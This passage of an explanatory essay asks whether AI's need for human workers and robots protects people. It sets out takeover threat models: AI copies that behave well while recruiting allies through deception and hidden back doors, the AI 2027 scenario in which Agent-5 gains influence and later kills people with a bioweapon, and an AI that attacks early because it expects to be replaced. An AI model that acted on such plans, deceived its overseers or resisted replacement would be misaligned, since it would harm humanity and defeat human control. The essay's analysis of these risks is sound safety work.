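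Cotra's ten-year timeline is therefore hard to meet if companies must develop a capable body before they can increase production. It is easier if today's bodies are nearly good enough, because companies can build factories while the software improves. Much of the gap between the two forecasts thus comes from the dispute over whether robots lack control or hardware. The forecasters also disagree about how well very intelligent AIs could work out knowledge that people never wrote down.

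### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. If hands remain poor, she wants to know whether engineers don't know how to build better ones or have no market for them. She would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose control software stopped improving, or if automation didn't spread through chip factories, power stations and the rest of the AI supply chain.

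Lee will watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands. If specialised machines boomed but there were few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role, because a robot bolted to the floor still needs somebody to bring it parts. Cotra disagrees on this point, because any machine that takes over human tasks reduces the number of people AI needs.

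The number of humanoids sold could be a misleading measure of how much AI still depends on people. Most humanoids still go to entertainment, data collection or research, so sales could rise a long way before the robots did much useful work. A more informative measure would be the hours of human labour that go into each processor, robot or unit of electricity, including the work at suppliers. If those hours halved every year and the AI industry stayed the same size, the number of people needed would fall from 20 million to about 20,000 in ten years.

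### A route without robots

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoids. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January article, she imagines these machines as similar to bacteria, reproducing within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and eventually running the AIs' own programs.

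Such machines wouldn't need magnets, reducers or a worldwide network of factories. They could also multiply fast. If they doubled every six hours and never ran out of food or energy, one gram of them would become a million tons in ten days.

Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves from simple materials, but they can't run an AI model or repair a power station. Forethought suggests that AIs might send tiny machines instructions, or give them something like an instinct to stop copying themselves and start building larger machines. Nobody has shown how to do either. Until one of these methods worked, the AIs would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the equipment that provides them.

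Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some ways but are nowhere close to building one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra replies that it is hard to put a low upper limit on the probability, because nobody knows how fast systems far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology.

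The laboratory work could slow AIs down however intelligent they are. Cells take time to grow, and somebody has to carry out the experiments. At first, people would probably do this under AI direction, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even with AI help. Professional scientists and better models would do much better, but they would still have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

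## Does AI's need for people protect them?

While AI systems still need people for physical work, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. That gives it a reason to keep people alive. But it could take power and keep them working, or wait until robots could replace them.

### The case for protection

AI Impacts developed the argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that the AI wouldn't have won such a conflict, because both sides can lose. The argument has four premises, the last of which is unstated:

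1. The AI has long-term goals, so it needs to survive.
2. To survive, it needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips.
3. Only people can supply these.
4. The AI understands this and acts accordingly.

Therefore, the AI won't kill everyone.

An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. That is only partly reassuring, because some people commit murder-suicide, and a person with that intention could order an AI to help.

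The argument also gives an AI a direct reason to spare only the people it needs. If it needs about 20 million, in line with Cotra's guess, that is only 0.25 per cent of the world's population. However, those workers would hardly carry on as usual while everyone else was dying.

### Taking power without killing anyone

Even if all four premises are true, an AI could take over and leave its workers alive. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if people are "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities working together to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to.

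The AIs' main advantage in his example is their number. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each.

Most of the copies would behave well and do useful work until they saw a good chance of winning. Meanwhile, some would recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment after the takeover. The allies could rent servers and buy land for the AIs, and since the property would legally belong to people, the authorities would struggle to recognise the danger. Other people might unknowingly manufacture robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control. Karnofsky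 presents these steps as speculative examples, so they show how a takeover could happen rather than how likely it is.

AI Impacts argues that enslaving or persuading everyone with the skills an AI needs would be much harder than winning over a small group, because those with the skills live all over the world and may have very different beliefs. But an AI might not have to persuade most of them. A technician at a power station already goes to work for a wage and doesn't need to know who really controls the company. If an AI gained control of companies and governments, it would take over their workforces too.

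The AI's dependence would then be a reason to keep its workers alive and healthy, but not to let them decide anything. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for AI to become self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

### Waiting for the robots

AI's need for people also lasts only until machines can do their work. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI called Agent-5 waits until then. By December 2027 it could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It therefore gives excellent advice and gains influence through ordinary politics. Senior officials talk to it for hours a day and feel helpless without it. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, and the public remembers earlier warnings about AI that did not come true.

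The summary of AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an AI called Agent-5 needs human workers only until it has enough robots. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones for new factories. Displaced workers move there for high pay and take instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues to expand its industry.

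A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even by the end of 2030. The scenario reaches that rate sooner because it assumes that an AI far more intelligent than any person designs the robots and runs the factories. With slower progress, people would have more years to notice the danger.

AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI prepares to survive without them. To be sure of surviving, the AI would have to practise making chips and running a power grid, which is much harder to hide than a lie about its goals. But in the AI 2027 scenario, people see the robot factories and welcome them because they want the robots for themselves. AI Impacts also says it would obviously be dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, but companies that automated their mines, power stations and chip factories to save money would together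 carry out much of that test without anyone asking for it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that AI depends on physical infrastructure. In an online supplement to the book, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, they conclude that an AI would therefore want material resources, whatever its goals, much as people live on the Earth's surface but dig deep mines for metal. By this reasoning, an AI's dependence gives it a motive to acquire robots as well as a motive to spare people. The book also tells a story of human extinction, but only as one example of how disaster might happen, as Astral Codex Ten explains in a review.

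An AI would find it harder to prepare an attack on people without willing human builders. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that people would see ordinary robot factories being built and attack them before they were finished. It suggests that an AI might first take over one country through a human puppet, build its robots there, partly underground, and then attack everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

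The post estimates that building the robots might take about a year, but says their industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. If it started at 1% of that size and doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to get there. Other countries would have a long time to discover the industry.

People's defences might improve during those years too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that if the scenario's AI had cured cancer and ageing by 2029, people in 2030 should also have a wearable device that could make and inject treatments for new infections. New manufacturing methods would let them produce such equipment locally, without global supply chains. Buterin admits that these arguments don't cover some weapons, such as mosquito-sized killer drones. Local manufacturing would also make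 it easier for an AI to do without the world's workers.

### Acting too early

An AI might also kill everyone before it was ready, either because it misjudged its own abilities or because it thought waiting was riskier. AI Impacts argues that an AI would be gambling its future on untested skills, but some gambles are worth taking. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of defeating people now and surviving without them, and q its estimate of the chance that it will succeed later if it waits. If it cares only about succeeding, it attacks when

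p > q.

Suppose p is 20%. An AI that expected people to leave it running for decades might put q at 90% and wait. But if it expected its developers to replace it within months, it might put q at 10% and attack. The AI's need for people lowers p, but the threat of replacement lowers q, so the developers' power to replace the AI could weaken the protection that this need gives people.

The AI's estimates could also be wrong. The first AI-designed brick robots worked in simulation but failed in reality, and an AI that had only simulated a world without people could similarly misjudge whether a power grid would keep running without them. It could then kill people and fail a few weeks later because it still needed them.

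A reader of the AI Impacts post objects that it exaggerates the AI's difficulties because it never considers how a resourceful AI would try to solve them. For instance, the AI wouldn't have to keep all of today's industry running. A few thousand processors powered by salvaged solar panels might give it years to learn how to do the rest. This plan would be desperate for an AI with other options, but it could seem acceptable to one that expected people to shut it down.

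### Could people refuse to work?

As long as AI needs workers, they could in theory stop a takeover by going on strike. To do that, they would have to notice the threat, agree to withhold their work, and cope without the AI systems they relied on.

A threat may be hard to notice until it is too late to stop. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares a takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which people who have been fairly peaceful start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Workers would also have to decide which AI systems to strike against, since an AI that planned to take over might behave just like one that didn't.

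Whether a strike would work depends on how easily an AI could replace the strikers. If AI needs N workers and C people are able and available to do the work, the strike succeeds only if the share who refuse is greater than

1 − N/C.

| Workers AI needs | People who could do the work | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 25 million | Over 20% |
| 1 million | 10 million | Over 90% |
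| 5,000 | 10 million | Over 99.95% |

People could therefore lose nearly all their bargaining power while AI still depended on them completely. This would happen faster if AI gave workers instructions through an earpiece, because more people could then do each job.

Specialists are an exception. If only 500 people could service a certain machine, they could stop its work alone, and such a small group might agree more easily. But it would also be easier to bribe or threaten. Paying 5,000 essential workers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, less than the value of the wafers that eight of the most advanced lithography machines can produce. AI Impacts' reply rests on the difficulty of controlling many people in many countries, so it weakens as the number of necessary workers falls.

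Strikers would also have to accept harming other people. Power workers could stop data centres much sooner than chip workers could. They could try to cut off only the data centres, but people would still suffer if hospitals, banks and food suppliers ran on AI by then. An AI could point this out to the strikers and to everyone who depended on them.

### What the persuasion experiments show

There is good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement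 again.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | Additional change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI. Its advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human-length messages sent at human typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at recognising false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

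In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

But the effects faded. In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the last experiment. The participants had also volunteered for online surveys and were talking to strangers, and giving up £1 is a much smaller decision than ending a strike against a dangerous AI. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could win over workers whose friends and colleagues were urging them to hold out.

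They are more worrying for the period before a strike, when an AI would only need to keep people from agreeing that there was a threat. It could talk to thousands of workers at once and return to each of them every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

People could lose power through automation even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to listen to them. Rulers who are funded by oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

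*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. Automated weapons would not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew. Workers would also lose influence over companies, because a strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

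Governments could tax the profits from AI and give the money to citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue.

This loss of influence could start long before AI was self-sufficient. A ruler would need only enough machines that the remaining workers and soldiers were few and easy to keep loyal. Competition would push governments to automate. Binder expects that a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a much larger one without it.

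In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can make it collapse by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore set off strikes, new political movements or serious conflict well before machines could replace everyone.

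Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would organise to stop the process. They expect companies that profit from automation to use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Opposition might still succeed, but people who organised while the state still needed their work and taxes would have far more power than those who organised later.

Oil wealth doesn't always make rulers ignore their people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government gets its money. But Norway's government still needs human soldiers and officials, so this doesn't show what would happen if machines replaced them.

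Binder doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. The machines that make drones could also build houses and hospitals, and he estimates that within about a decade of full automation, everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now. Governments could then afford to be generous, but citizens would have little power to insist on it.

### Keeping machines dependent on purpose

People could also try to preserve some of their power by making sure machines continue to need them. Chirikjian (2022), whose group built the self-copying LEGO robots, argues in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* that self-copying machines are safer if they need vitamin parts they can't make. He is thinking of factories in space. Sending them computers and lasers from Earth would make them easier to build and keep them from multiplying out of control.

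The part would have to be hard to make. Chirikjian measures a machine's "degree of self-replication" by dividing the complexity of the whole system by the complexity of the parts it starts with, or of the most complex part if they vary widely. A robot with a complexity of 10,000 units has a degree of only 10 if its most complex supplied part has 1,000. If it could build itself from parts with a complexity of 1, its degree would be 10,000. He puts the robots built so far in the tens or hundreds and suggests that a bacterium might reach millions. A computer chip would therefore be a much better safeguard than a screw, which a robot could soon learn to make.

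Withholding the part would stop robots from multiplying but wouldn't immediately disable existing ones. If the part lasted five years on average and failed at random, half the robots would still be working three and a half years after the last delivery. If it wore out within a month, withholding it would stop the robots sooner, unless they had a stockpile. An AI might also find a substitute or pay people to keep making the part.

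Manufacturers would have their own reasons to remove the dependence. After the magnet shortage, for example, Musk said that Tesla had to be able to make every part domestically. A deliberate restriction could provoke the same response, even if it was meant to protect people.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss broader limits, such as laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, bans on AI systems owning property, and taxes on AI profits to pay for human work. They think these would mostly provide more time. The more such a limit costs, the more companies gain by avoiding it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may become the most powerful.

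A country that requires its robots to contain a part made by people could fall far behind a rival that doesn't. Suppose the supply of that part limits the country's fleet to growing by 20% a year, while the rival's fleet doubles every year. If they start with equal numbers, the rival has about 13 times as many robots after five years and 165 times as many after ten. Binder points out that even if the United States and China both adopted such a rule, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

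Such a rule would be easiest to enforce where there are very few suppliers, as with ASML's lithography machines. The Dutch government and its allies could in principle require ASML to keep people in essential jobs. But robots can use simpler chips for their joints, and a country that objected to the rule would have another reason to develop its own machines.
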